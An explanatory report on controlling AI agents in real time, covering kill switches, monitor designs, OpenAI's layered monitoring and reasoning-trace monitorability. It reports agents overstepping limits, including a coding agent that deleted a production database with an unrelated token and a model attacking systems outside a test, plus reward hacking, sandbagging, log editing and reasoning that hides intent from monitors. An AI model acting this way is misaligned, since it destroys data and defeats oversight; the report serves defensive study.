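# Active control of AI agents: real-time detection, permission revocation and shutdown

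## What does active control of an AI agent add to monitoring?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. Companies let agents write code, process payroll and give employees access to systems. AI laboratories run them in large numbers while training and testing new models. An agent's mistakes can therefore affect live systems before anyone has read its output. Companies buy platforms to monitor their agents, and laboratories build their own. Some platforms only record and report what agents do, while others can also block an action, pause the agent, withdraw its access or shut it down. The value of these controls depends mostly on whether they take effect in time to prevent or limit harm.

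### How an agent acts on a live system

The model only produces text. The harness is the software that passes the model its context, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to run a command, query a system or change something outside the model. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, which could take hundreds of calls. The agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of inputs, reasoning, calls and results in one run.

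In one of Bolin's examples, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The model outputs a request that names the shell tool, the command `cat README.md` (which prints the file) and the folder to run it in. Nothing happens on the machine until the harness reads the request and runs the command. The harness then copies the file's text back into the prompt.

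That command only reads. The same shell tool could also run a command that sends an instruction over the internet to a cloud provider. If the instruction includes a valid access token, a credential that lets its bearer use a system, the provider's server carries it out, and the harness can no longer control the change.

So the model's text must pass through at least two pieces of ordinary software before it has an effect, the harness and the receiving server, and either can block it. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), recommends treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output other software must validate before execution. Harnesses do this unevenly. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, an isolated workspace with limits on files and network access, but Bolin notes that the sandbox doesn't cover tools from outside servers, which must enforce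 their own guardrails.

### From watching to intervening

Passive monitoring means recording, displaying or alerting on what an agent does, with no power to change it. Active control joins monitoring to a mechanism that can block, hold, restrict or stop the agent while it runs. A company can have excellent dashboards and no active control at all. The possible responses, from the weakest to the most forceful, look like this:

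| Response | What changes for the agent | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Nothing; the platform records the action | There is nothing to undo |
| Alert | Nothing, unless the recipient acts | There is nothing to undo |
| Hold for approval | The action waits for a verdict | Yes, approval releases it |
| Block | One action fails and the agent carries on | Yes, by allowing a second attempt |
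| Restrict permissions | A whole class of actions fails from then on | Yes, by granting access again |
| Quarantine | The agent's traffic stops; its state stays intact for investigation | Yes, by lifting the block |
| Shut down | The run ends | In part: a restart may lose unfinished work |

The last column describes the response, not the harm. An operator can lift a quarantine in a moment but cannot recall an email the agent sent before the quarantine began.

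Blocking an action may not stop an agent from reaching its goal, because the harness returns the refusal to the model as another result, and the model can then try a different route. Revoking a permission closes more of those routes, provided the operator knows every credential the agent can reach.

Vendors sell various combinations of these responses as a "kill switch", and the two examples here rely on the vendors' own descriptions. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a stage demonstration by ServiceNow, a maker of workflow software. The simulated agent carried a hidden instruction to set shipping to one dollar and keep the change out of the log. One button revoked the agent's permissions, traced its actions across the systems it had touched and opened a security incident. In the table's terms, this combines a restriction of permissions with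 a log and an alert. JetStream, a security vendor, uses the term for a product that can isolate and reboot one agent while the rest of the system keeps running, as co-founder Jared Phipps told IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*. He argues that most rogue agents are stuck in a loop and wasting money, so stopping everything would cost more than it saves.

Several kinds of company sell such platforms. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, added identity management by buying Veza, whose product maps the permissions of people, machines and AI agents. Nvidia, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike have developed kill switches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds*. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, which it announced on 28 September 2026, is open source and combines agent monitoring, restricted workspaces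 and access enforcement, according to IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*. AI laboratories also build systems for their own agents. OpenAI, for example, announced one called Control Room in November 2026.

### The time budget

Any intervention after an action has begun is a race, and the agent has a head start. The time during which the agent can still do damage, its exposure, has three parts:

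exposure = time to detect + time to decide + time to enforce

An intervention prevents the harm only if this sum is shorter than the time the harm takes, with both measured from the start of the harmful action. Dehghantanha proposes a related measure, Time-to-Contain, for evaluating agent security.

OpenAI has published figures for two of the three terms in its own case, the time to decide and the time to enforce. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also notes that this figure covers only enforcement, and adds that OpenAI has disclosed no independent test of it. Deciding can take much longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that, under a rule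 OpenAI introduced in August 2026, a process halts if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false. If a case used up both limits, 30 minutes and 35 seconds would pass after detection, about 2% of it spent on enforcement.

Stopping an agent late can still prevent some of the harm if the harm builds up over time, but not if it happens in a single step. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* covers an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. If the allegation is true and the deletions ran at a steady rate, stopping the agent after 35 seconds would have saved roughly 31,700 files.

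Blocking before execution holds an action until the check finishes, so the action cannot cause harm before then. This delays every checked action, including the harmless ones. The check also has to run at an enforcement point, a place such as the harness or the receiving server where software can refuse the request.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Vendors like to cite the deletion of a production database (the one holding a business's live data) at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The two fullest accounts come from PocketOS's founder and its cloud provider, Railway. Both have something to defend, but they agree on how it happened.

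In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, the company's test copy of its system, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` command. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

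Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side and confirms the command. The token had access to everything in the account, the broadest level Railway offers. Railway's API ran such deletions immediately with no way to undo them, while the same deletion from the dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours.

The accounts differ on the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also holds off-site disaster backups, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the interface. The outcome favours Railway on this point. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's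 entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the data was restored, "apparently in full", and reproduces Crane's confirmation of 27 April.

The data was deleted but later recovered. In the meantime, rental companies spent a Saturday with customers at the counter and no record of who they were. People selling a remedy tend to leave out the recovery. Bill McDermott, ServiceNow's chief executive, told the story to 25,000 people on 5 May. In Lichtenberg's report of the event, which calls the company "Rabbit OS", the database and every backup are gone, with no mention of a recovery.

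It is not quite clear when the nine seconds began. Crane ties them to the API call, which would mean that the agent searched for a token earlier and a monitor would have had more than nine seconds to notice something odd. If they began when the agent decided to delete, they include the search.

Crane also prints what he calls the agent's confession, in which it lists the rules it broke. An explanation that a model writes on request after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. But the confession is consistent with Crane's separate statement that both Cursor's instructions and his own project rules told the agent to avoid destructive commands. Those rules were text in a prompt, and no software enforced them.

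A log would have recorded the file the agent opened, the token it used and the identifier of the volume. Those records would have helped with recovery and any later dispute, but they would not have prevented the damage.

Shutdown does little better. Railway's server performed the deletion, so stopping Cursor or the model after the request was sent would not have cancelled it. A control with Control Room's 35-second maximum could have arrived 26 seconds late even if detection and decision had taken no time. A shutdown could still have prevented a second mistake. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, sometimes making things worse while trying to repair it.

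If someone had revoked the token before the request arrived, Railway's server would have refused the call. Revoking it afterwards could only have protected whatever else the token gave access to, which was the whole account. A platform that withdraws the credentials a company has issued to its agent would probably have missed this token, since nobody had issued it to the agent. A narrower token would have been better protection. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, and Abdelwahab answers that narrower scopes existed. Both can be right, because the workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works. Only the sign-in route for third-party apps has finer permissions, and Crane needed a command-line token that could only change domains.

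An approval step is the only response on this list for which the nine seconds would not have mattered. Either Cursor's harness or Railway's API could have held the command until a person approved it. Crane does not say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running shell commands, and Railway's API did not require confirmation. The approver might still have agreed to the deletion, because the command identified the volume by a string of characters and did not show that the volume held production data. But the task did not call for deleting anything, so a person who read the command would have had good reason to refuse.

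A person would almost certainly have failed to read an alert, understand it and act within nine seconds. Crane was quick by ordinary standards and had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. In a survey by the vendor WanAware, cited by IT Brew, only 26% of IT leaders thought they could measure a rogue agent's impact within minutes. An alert could have helped only if something earlier had set it off, such as the agent opening a file of credentials unrelated to its task.

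Railway's remedy was to make deletions through the API reversible for 48 hours, as deletions from the dashboard already were. Under the new rule, the agent could have sent the same command and Crane could have reversed it himself without reacting any faster, because ten minutes is well within that window.

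## How does a platform detect in real time that an agent is going wrong?

Railway's 48-hour window helps even if nobody notices the mistake until the next day. Most harmful actions come with no such window. Nobody can take back a customer list that an agent has posted online, so a monitor has to recognise the trouble while there is still time to act on it. The four main kinds of monitor differ mostly in what they look at. (A token, in the last row, is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model writes. It has nothing to do with an access token.)

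| Monitor | Input | Computation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The requested tool call, sometimes with the state of the system | Compares it with conditions that a person wrote in advance | Misses whatever nobody wrote a rule for |
| Baseline of normal behaviour | Records of past runs, and the current run | Checks how far the current run departs from the past ones | Flags harmless novelty and misses harm that looks routine |
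| Second model as judge | The text of the trajectory, with or without the reasoning trace | Produces a verdict or a score | Slow and costly, and can accept a plausible but harmful step |
| Activation classifier | The numbers that the agent's model computes internally for each token | Turns them into a risk score | Needs access to the model's internals and may miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour |

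### Fixed rules

A rule that flagged every `volumeDelete` call would have caught the command that hit PocketOS. Checks like this take almost no time and always give the same answer for the same input, and anyone can look up why the alarm went off. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) distinguishes filters that search a language model's output for forbidden patterns from domain-specific constraints, which can also cover the order of events.

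The order of an agent's requests can matter more than any single request. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University discusses an OpenAI agent whose task was to summarise public data on medical spending. When Australia's Medicare website denied it access by one route, it tried another. Arora argues that the monitoring system should have treated this as a warning sign. A simple rule could flag any refusal followed by another attempt at the same resource. But it would also flag an agent that mistyped a file name and tried again, so someone has to decide which refusals should stop an agent from trying again.

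Arora says a monitor "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", and he expects many organisations to deploy agents without spelling out what the agents may do. No detector can make up for that omission, but it weakens rules most, because they cover only what somebody thought to write down.

### Baselines of normal behaviour

Instead of relying on a written rule, a platform can compare an agent's behavior with a baseline, which records the tools the agent usually calls and in what proportion, how often, with what arguments and in what order. If an agent that normally opens forty customer records an hour suddenly opens forty thousand, the change stands out even though no rule mentions customer records.

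*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a baseline from the order and content of tool calls. It takes its data from a gateway, a server through which the agent's tool requests pass, so it doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning. One of the test agents works for a clinic. It looks up symptom keywords that match a patient's description, uses a triage tool to find which departments the patient should visit, and fetches a checklist from each department.

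TraceAegis sorts the tools into levels by where they appear in past runs. The keyword tool comes first and the triage tool second. The tools of the 18 departments share a third level because different runs call them in different orders. The system then cuts each run into short units that follow the levels. A run for a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress yields two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry. A language model reads each unit and writes down the conditions under which the agent took that path. It then merges units of the same shape into a general rule, such as "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

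TraceAegis flags a new run immediately if it contains a unit that never occurred in the past runs. If every unit has occurred before, a language model compares the run's content with the general rules and flags any mismatch, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

To test the system, Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones for each of two agents, the clinic agent and one that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Half of the abnormal runs followed an unfamiliar sequence, for instance because a tool's response contained a malicious instruction. The other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. For comparison, Liu and colleagues asked the same language models to find the abnormal runs without TraceAegis. The table gives the results for the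 two models that did best with TraceAegis. Recall is the share of abnormal runs that the monitor flagged, and precision is the share of flagged runs that were abnormal.

| Model and agent | Recall alone | Recall with TraceAegis | Precision alone | Precision with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 77.7% | 96.3% | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, purchasing | 75.7% | 93.3% | 95.0% | 93.0% |
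| GPT-OSS-120B, clinic | 77.7% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 92.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, purchasing | 49.0% | 93.3% | 95.5% | 94.0% |

Almost all of the gain is in recall, and precision was slightly lower with TraceAegis in three of the four rows. TraceAegis helped most with purchase requests that had a familiar sequence but the wrong content. GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of those 150 runs alone and 130 with TraceAegis.

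The published figures are consistent only if the tests contained about as many normal runs as abnormal ones. If so, TraceAegis flagged between 3% and 8% of the normal runs in these four tests. Companies don't use agents that misbehave half the time, and where abnormal runs are rare, precision would be far lower than the table shows.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, where in-house security testers attacked an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in code. In one attack, a payload hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. Every step belonged to the normal workflow, and only the order was wrong. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 runs with a manipulated path (94.3%). This is encouraging because the agent was a production system, but they give no false positive rate for the exercise.

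All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow, whereas a coding agent such as Cursor puts together a new sequence of commands for nearly every task. A monitor that flagged every unfamiliar sequence would flag much of the coding agent's legitimate work. Liu and colleagues also class TraceAegis with methods that analyse a run after it has ended, so their results do not show that it could stop a run in progress. The check on order could probably run as each call arrives, but the check on content has to wait for a language model to respond.

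### Predicting a violation

A platform can also use past runs to predict where the current one is heading. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety rules tend to trigger only when a violation is imminent or has already happened. In one example, a household robot turns on the stove to cook dinner and then goes to fetch a parcel from the porch. Both actions are fine on their own, but the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A plain rule would not trigger until the ten minutes were up.

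ProbGuard estimates how likely the robot is to break the requirement later on. An expert first chooses the yes-or-no facts that matter: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each possible combination is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities:

P(i → j) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

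Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the total number of recorded moves out of state i, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow state i. The added 1 keeps the system from treating a move as impossible just because it isn't in the records. In the stove example, the probability of going from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" to "stove on" is 31 in 184, or about 17%.

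The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses it to calculate the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when this falls below a threshold that the operator sets. With a threshold of 0.9, a robot about to leave the kitchen with a 0.86 chance of staying safe would trigger a warning. The calculation averaged 430 milliseconds per decision in the household tests. Wang and colleagues cut this to under 50 milliseconds by calculating the probabilities for all states in advance, which is fast enough to check an action before it runs.

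ProbGuard was tested on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model. Without a monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of its tasks. When ProbGuard stopped the agent at the strictest threshold, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.6%, but much of that drop came from the agent hardly finishing anything, as it completed only 10.4% of its tasks. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt instead of stopping it gave a better balance, with 14.1% unsafe behaviour and 47.7% of tasks completed.

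A second test used a driving simulator, whose control software is not a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. At a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

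Neither test involved an agent working on a company's systems, where the relevant facts are harder to list in advance. A chain built for PocketOS could have accounted for "the access token comes from a file unrelated to the task" only if someone had thought to include that fact. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs. They acknowledge that this is too few for a formal guarantee of accuracy, which would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household agent.

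### A second model as judge

A language model used as a monitor can judge an agent's trajectory without a list of states or a record of past runs. Given the task and the agent's actions, it can work out that deleting a storage volume has little to do with fixing a credential. If it also has the agent's reasoning trace, it may catch an intention before the agent acts on it.

The five models that worked alone in the TraceAegis tests were judges of this kind, and their recall across two agents ranged from 35% to 82%. All five are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a current judge would probably do better. But GPT-OSS-120B's result of 13 out of 150 shows how a judge can fail. The sequence looked right and each value was plausible on its own, but the model had no record of which items belonged to which purchasing division.

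Ferrando warns that querying a language model may take too long for systems with strict deadlines, such as cars or surgical robots, and suggests smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Office agents have looser deadlines. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable before a deletion, but the same delay before each of several hundred file reads would make the agent much less useful. The judge also has to read text that an attacker may have written, such as a web page with hidden instructions for both the agent and the judge.

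### Classifiers on internal activations

To produce each token, a language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, its activations. A classifier can learn from examples which patterns in these numbers accompany bad behaviour. The simplest form is a linear probe:

score = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each activation in the list h by its learned weight in the list w, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to map the total to a number between 0 and 1. This takes very little compute compared with producing a token, so a probe can run on every token.

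AI laboratories have already built such classifiers to detect misuse by human users. A research digest, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which probes screen the traffic and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes target chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological risks. They use all the model's layers and check both the user's request and the answer. Google DeepMind's probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They use a single middle layer and check only the request, and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method tested.

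An agent that goes wrong on its own is harder to detect than a user who asks for something dangerous, partly because there are fewer confirmed examples to learn from. According to the digest, neither system deals with a model that learns during training to evade the probe. A company that uses a developer's model over the internet also normally receives only the text, not the activations, so in practice this kind of monitoring is limited to the developer and to companies that run an open model on their own machines.

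### One action or the whole trajectory?

A monitor can judge each action by itself or together with everything that came before it. Judging actions one at a time takes little computation and can happen before each action runs, but it misses harm that comes from a combination of actions. At PocketOS, each step the agent took before the deletion was something coding agents do every day, and was suspicious only in the context of the task. The action-level rule on `volumeDelete` would have caught the last step, but only because deletion is suspicious by itself. If the agent had used the token to copy the data instead, each step might have looked normal.

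According to Arora, current systems miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to set off an alarm. He also describes agents that gain access to one tool at a time until they do far more than anyone approved. Even a judge with the agent's full history misses some cases. Arora adds that when several agents coordinate, the pattern may be visible only across the whole group.

Judging the whole trajectory takes far more computing. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps of 500 tokens each. A judge that looks at each step alone processes 100,000 tokens. A judge that starts again from the beginning after every step processes

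500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 10,050,000 tokens,

about a hundred times as many, and the ratio grows with the length of the run. Judges can avoid much of this work by storing intermediate results for text they have already processed. They can also check less often, but then the wait between checks adds to the time to detect.

Checking every action also gives the monitor more chances to be wrong. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, about 18% of harmless 200-step trajectories will have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). A vendor's false positive rate therefore means little unless the vendor also says whether it is per action or per trajectory.

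### Rare harm and false alarms

How many alarms are real depends on how common the harm is as well as on the quality of the monitor. Let π be the base rate, the share of trajectories that are harmful, r the monitor's recall and f its false positive rate. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a company runs 10 million trajectories, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would be very good by the standards of the published tests. It would raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision would be 0.9%. At ten minutes per alarm, staff would need nearly 1,700 hours to review them all. At the rates from its best result in the clinic test, with DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis would catch 96 of the 100 harmful trajectories but raise roughly 330,000 false alarms.

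The usual remedy is a second stage that examines only what the first has flagged. If it has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first stage's, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain. Precision rises to 45%, and reviewing the 181 alarms takes about 30 hours. However, the system now misses 19 harmful trajectories instead of 10. The second stage examines only about one trajectory in a thousand, so it can cost a thousand times as much per trajectory as the first and only double the total cost.

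It is optimistic to assume that the two stages make errors independently, because many of the harmless trajectories that the first stage flags will look harmful. An example is an authorised security test in which the agent scans a network and tries to break in. A second monitor may well make the same mistake. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless trajectories passed on by the first stage, instead of 1%, 2,000 false alarms would remain instead of 100.

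Dependence can have the opposite effect on true alarms. The first stage may catch only the blatant harmful trajectories, in which case the second stage would keep more than 90% of them. The subtle ones that the first stage missed never reach the second. To get accurate figures, a company should measure the second stage on the cases that the first passes on, rather than on a general test set.

### OpenAI's staged system

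OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes internal monitoring built along these lines. Activation classifiers run at every token the model produces and escalate possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each more capable and more expensive than the last. The investigators examine the agent's tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

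OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The figure varies widely between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate how much monitoring adds overall. If the share were a quarter, monitoring would add about 5% to the total. OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass the cost on to customers.

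In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors first flagging a concern. Adding the time limits for deciding and enforcing, a case could run for just over an hour after the first flag. Detection can be faster in practice. OpenAI says that in September its monitors caught a real escape from an isolated training environment within 15 minutes.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) gave a fuller description on 29 October, setting out four layers, numbered 0 to 3, that come before any human response. Layer 0 is the activation probes. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company tunes them to catch as many cases as possible, even if that causes false alarms. Layer 1 is a model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Layer 2 is an investigative agent that can read the monitored agent's whole history and run code in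 an isolated environment to reconstruct what happened. On sensitive workloads, layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The October account also qualifies the August one. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that training runs of the most advanced models and internal use of Codex skip the probes and go straight to layer 1. It attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. The layer 1 model checks this work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space, so no classifier runs on every token for some of the riskiest work. A turn can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the check at the end may come long after a harmful one.

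NDTV Profit also reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for this work. At 30-minute intervals, a review would begin an average of 15 minutes after trouble started, assuming trouble is equally likely to start at any point between checks. That would still be too slow for a case like PocketOS, but it could cut short an attack that takes many hours.

OpenAI has widened its monitoring since August, when it required monitoring of training and evaluations that involved tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and of all tool use by the more capable Astra. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

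Some layers are more likely than others to repeat the agent's errors. Diario TI reports that the layer 1 model works from the same context that the agent had when it acted. The reviewer needs that context, but a document that misled the agent into treating an action as permitted may mislead the reviewer too. Layer 3 is better protected because network logs come from outside the conversation. They also provide a check on an agent that edits its own activity logs, which is another item on Arora's list.

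OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, so it also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. In the example of 10 million trajectories, the first stage missed ten harmful ones. A 5% sample would send about 500,000 extra trajectories to the second stage and include, on average, 0.5 of those ten. Sampling at this rate can reveal common problems that the probes miss, but it's a poor way to catch rare ones.

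OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitoring misses in open-ended real traffic, according to IT Brief UK. That is the most important number in the calculation. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, where it knows what they should find. But these tests can measure recall only for kinds of misbehaviour that have already happened or that somebody has thought to simulate, and recall for other kinds could be much lower.

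## How far does supervision depend on reading the agent's reasoning?

OpenAI's automated investigators read the agent's reasoning, when there is any, as well as its actions. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while it works out what to do, before it answers or calls a tool. At PocketOS, reading the trace might have given an earlier warning. If the agent wrote down its plan to delete a volume, a monitor could have flagged the plan while the agent was still searching for a token. Railway's server would have refused a revoked token whatever the agent had written.

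### Which steps use the trace

| Step | What the trace can add | Without the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a plan before the agent acts on it | The plan | Possible only if earlier actions look odd |
| Tell a mistake from a deliberate act | The agent's stated reason | Often guesswork |
| Investigate after an incident | Why the agent took each step | Logs still show what it did and in what order |
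| Refuse a tool call | Nothing | Works as before |
| Revoke a token | Nothing | Works as before |
| Cut off the model | Nothing | Works as before |

Refusing an agent's actions, revoking its permissions and cutting it off would work even if the agent wrote no reasoning. But the decision to use these controls may depend on a reasoning trace. If a company revokes tokens only when a monitor reading the trace raises an alarm, the token stays active when the trace is uninformative. A standing rule that refuses every deletion of production data avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the trace.

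An operator would rewrite the instructions if an agent had misunderstood them, but would probably take the agent offline if it had understood them and gone ahead anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises where it seemed to have internet access by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise. Its reasoning indicates that this was probably not an oversight, though someone who saw only the commands might think it was. In a group of runs that were especially likely to produce such attacks, Astra considered the limits every time and still often broke them. The reasoning also showed, as the commands could not, that Astra often considered that the whole setting might be simulated. AISI does not yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions.

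### What a monitor misses when it sees only actions

The early evidence that reading an agent's reasoning helps supervision comes from Bowen Baker and colleagues, who published their results in March 2025. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, cites their work for the claim that monitors that read reasoning can catch misbehaviour more effectively than monitors that see only actions. Reading the reasoning helped because models that exploited flaws in their training tasks often wrote that they were doing so, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

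OpenAI has since built a larger set of tests, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. An agent does a task, and a second model answers a question about what the agent did. In some tests the researchers add something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor has to work out whether it influenced the answer. Other tests ask which steps the agent took, for example which theorem it used in a proof, or whether its output has a certain property, such as code that cheats on a test. The score combines recall with the false positive rate. In its basic form it is

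g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

so a monitor that flags everything scores 0 and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares three versions of the monitor: one that saw only the reasoning, one that saw only the actions and final output, and one that saw everything. The two that could read the reasoning did substantially better than the one that couldn't, and scores generally rose as the traces got longer. OpenAI found the same pattern with Astra. However, questions such as whether a hint influenced an answer are almost bound to favour a monitor that can read the reasoning, so the average over such tests is little evidence of how many database deletions an action-only monitor would miss.

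Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, give a better idea of where the advantage lies. They used Terminal Wrench, a collection of recorded runs in which agents solve coding tasks on a command line and an automatic checker decides whether they succeeded. In 984 of the runs the agent did the work. In another 1,095 it cheated, for instance by writing the expected answer straight into the output file. A language model rated how suspicious each run looked, either with the agent's reasoning or without it. Over the whole collection, removing the reasoning lowers the judge's AUC from 0.97 to 0.92. (The AUC is the probability that the judge rates a random hack as more suspicious than a random honest run.)

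That seemingly modest loss is concentrated in one group of hacks. Shiromani and Richter estimate that about 77% of hacks can be detected from the actions alone. A monitor that could read the reasoning caught the other 23% (251 hacks), and a second monitor that could not read it missed them. With other monitors and false positive rates, the share that needed the reasoning ranged from 9.7% to 43.7%. The 77% is what remains after subtracting the 251 hacks, so it may include some that neither monitor caught.

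The monitor needed the agent's reasoning to catch 34% of the hacks that consisted of hollow or partial work, compared with 9% of those that tampered with programs or scores. A command that replaces a program looks bad in any context, whereas a skipped step could be an oversight. A company that mainly fears a deleted database therefore loses little by monitoring only actions, but one that has agents test its software, and cannot easily check whether they did, loses more.

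OpenAI similarly thinks a monitor given only an agent's actions can flag highly destructive ones, but not subtle misbehaviour such as sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test or in safety research). In its simulated sabotage tests, where the agent had reason to hide its purpose, monitors with access to the actions did significantly better than monitors given only the reasoning. Reading the reasoning without the actions is therefore a poor way to supervise an agent that changes live systems.

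*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that access to an agent's reasoning helped monitors when the reasoning mentioned a hidden side task and the tool calls showed no sign of it. The paper still uses action-only monitors as its main setting because they keep working when reasoning traces are missing or misleading. Arike and colleagues (2026), whom Shiromani and Richter cite, found that withholding the reasoning could make a monitor more accurate.

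### A trace can omit what drove the action

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways a trace can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. It may need to write the text to reach the answer, even though the words do not describe what it is computing. Or it may hide information in its choice of words.

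A monitor does not need the agent's reasoning trace to be completely faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication and leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4. Any monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow the trace. For this reason OpenAI measures monitorability, which is whether a monitor can correctly predict a given property of the agent's behaviour. An omission matters when the monitor cannot fill it in, such as when the trace leaves out the real reason for an answer.

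In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues had a language model rate whether a person could follow a model's reasoning trace and whether the trace contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The results were encouraging, with several leading models scoring high on difficult tasks. But the researchers warned that the method measures how models reason by default, not what a model could do to evade a monitor.

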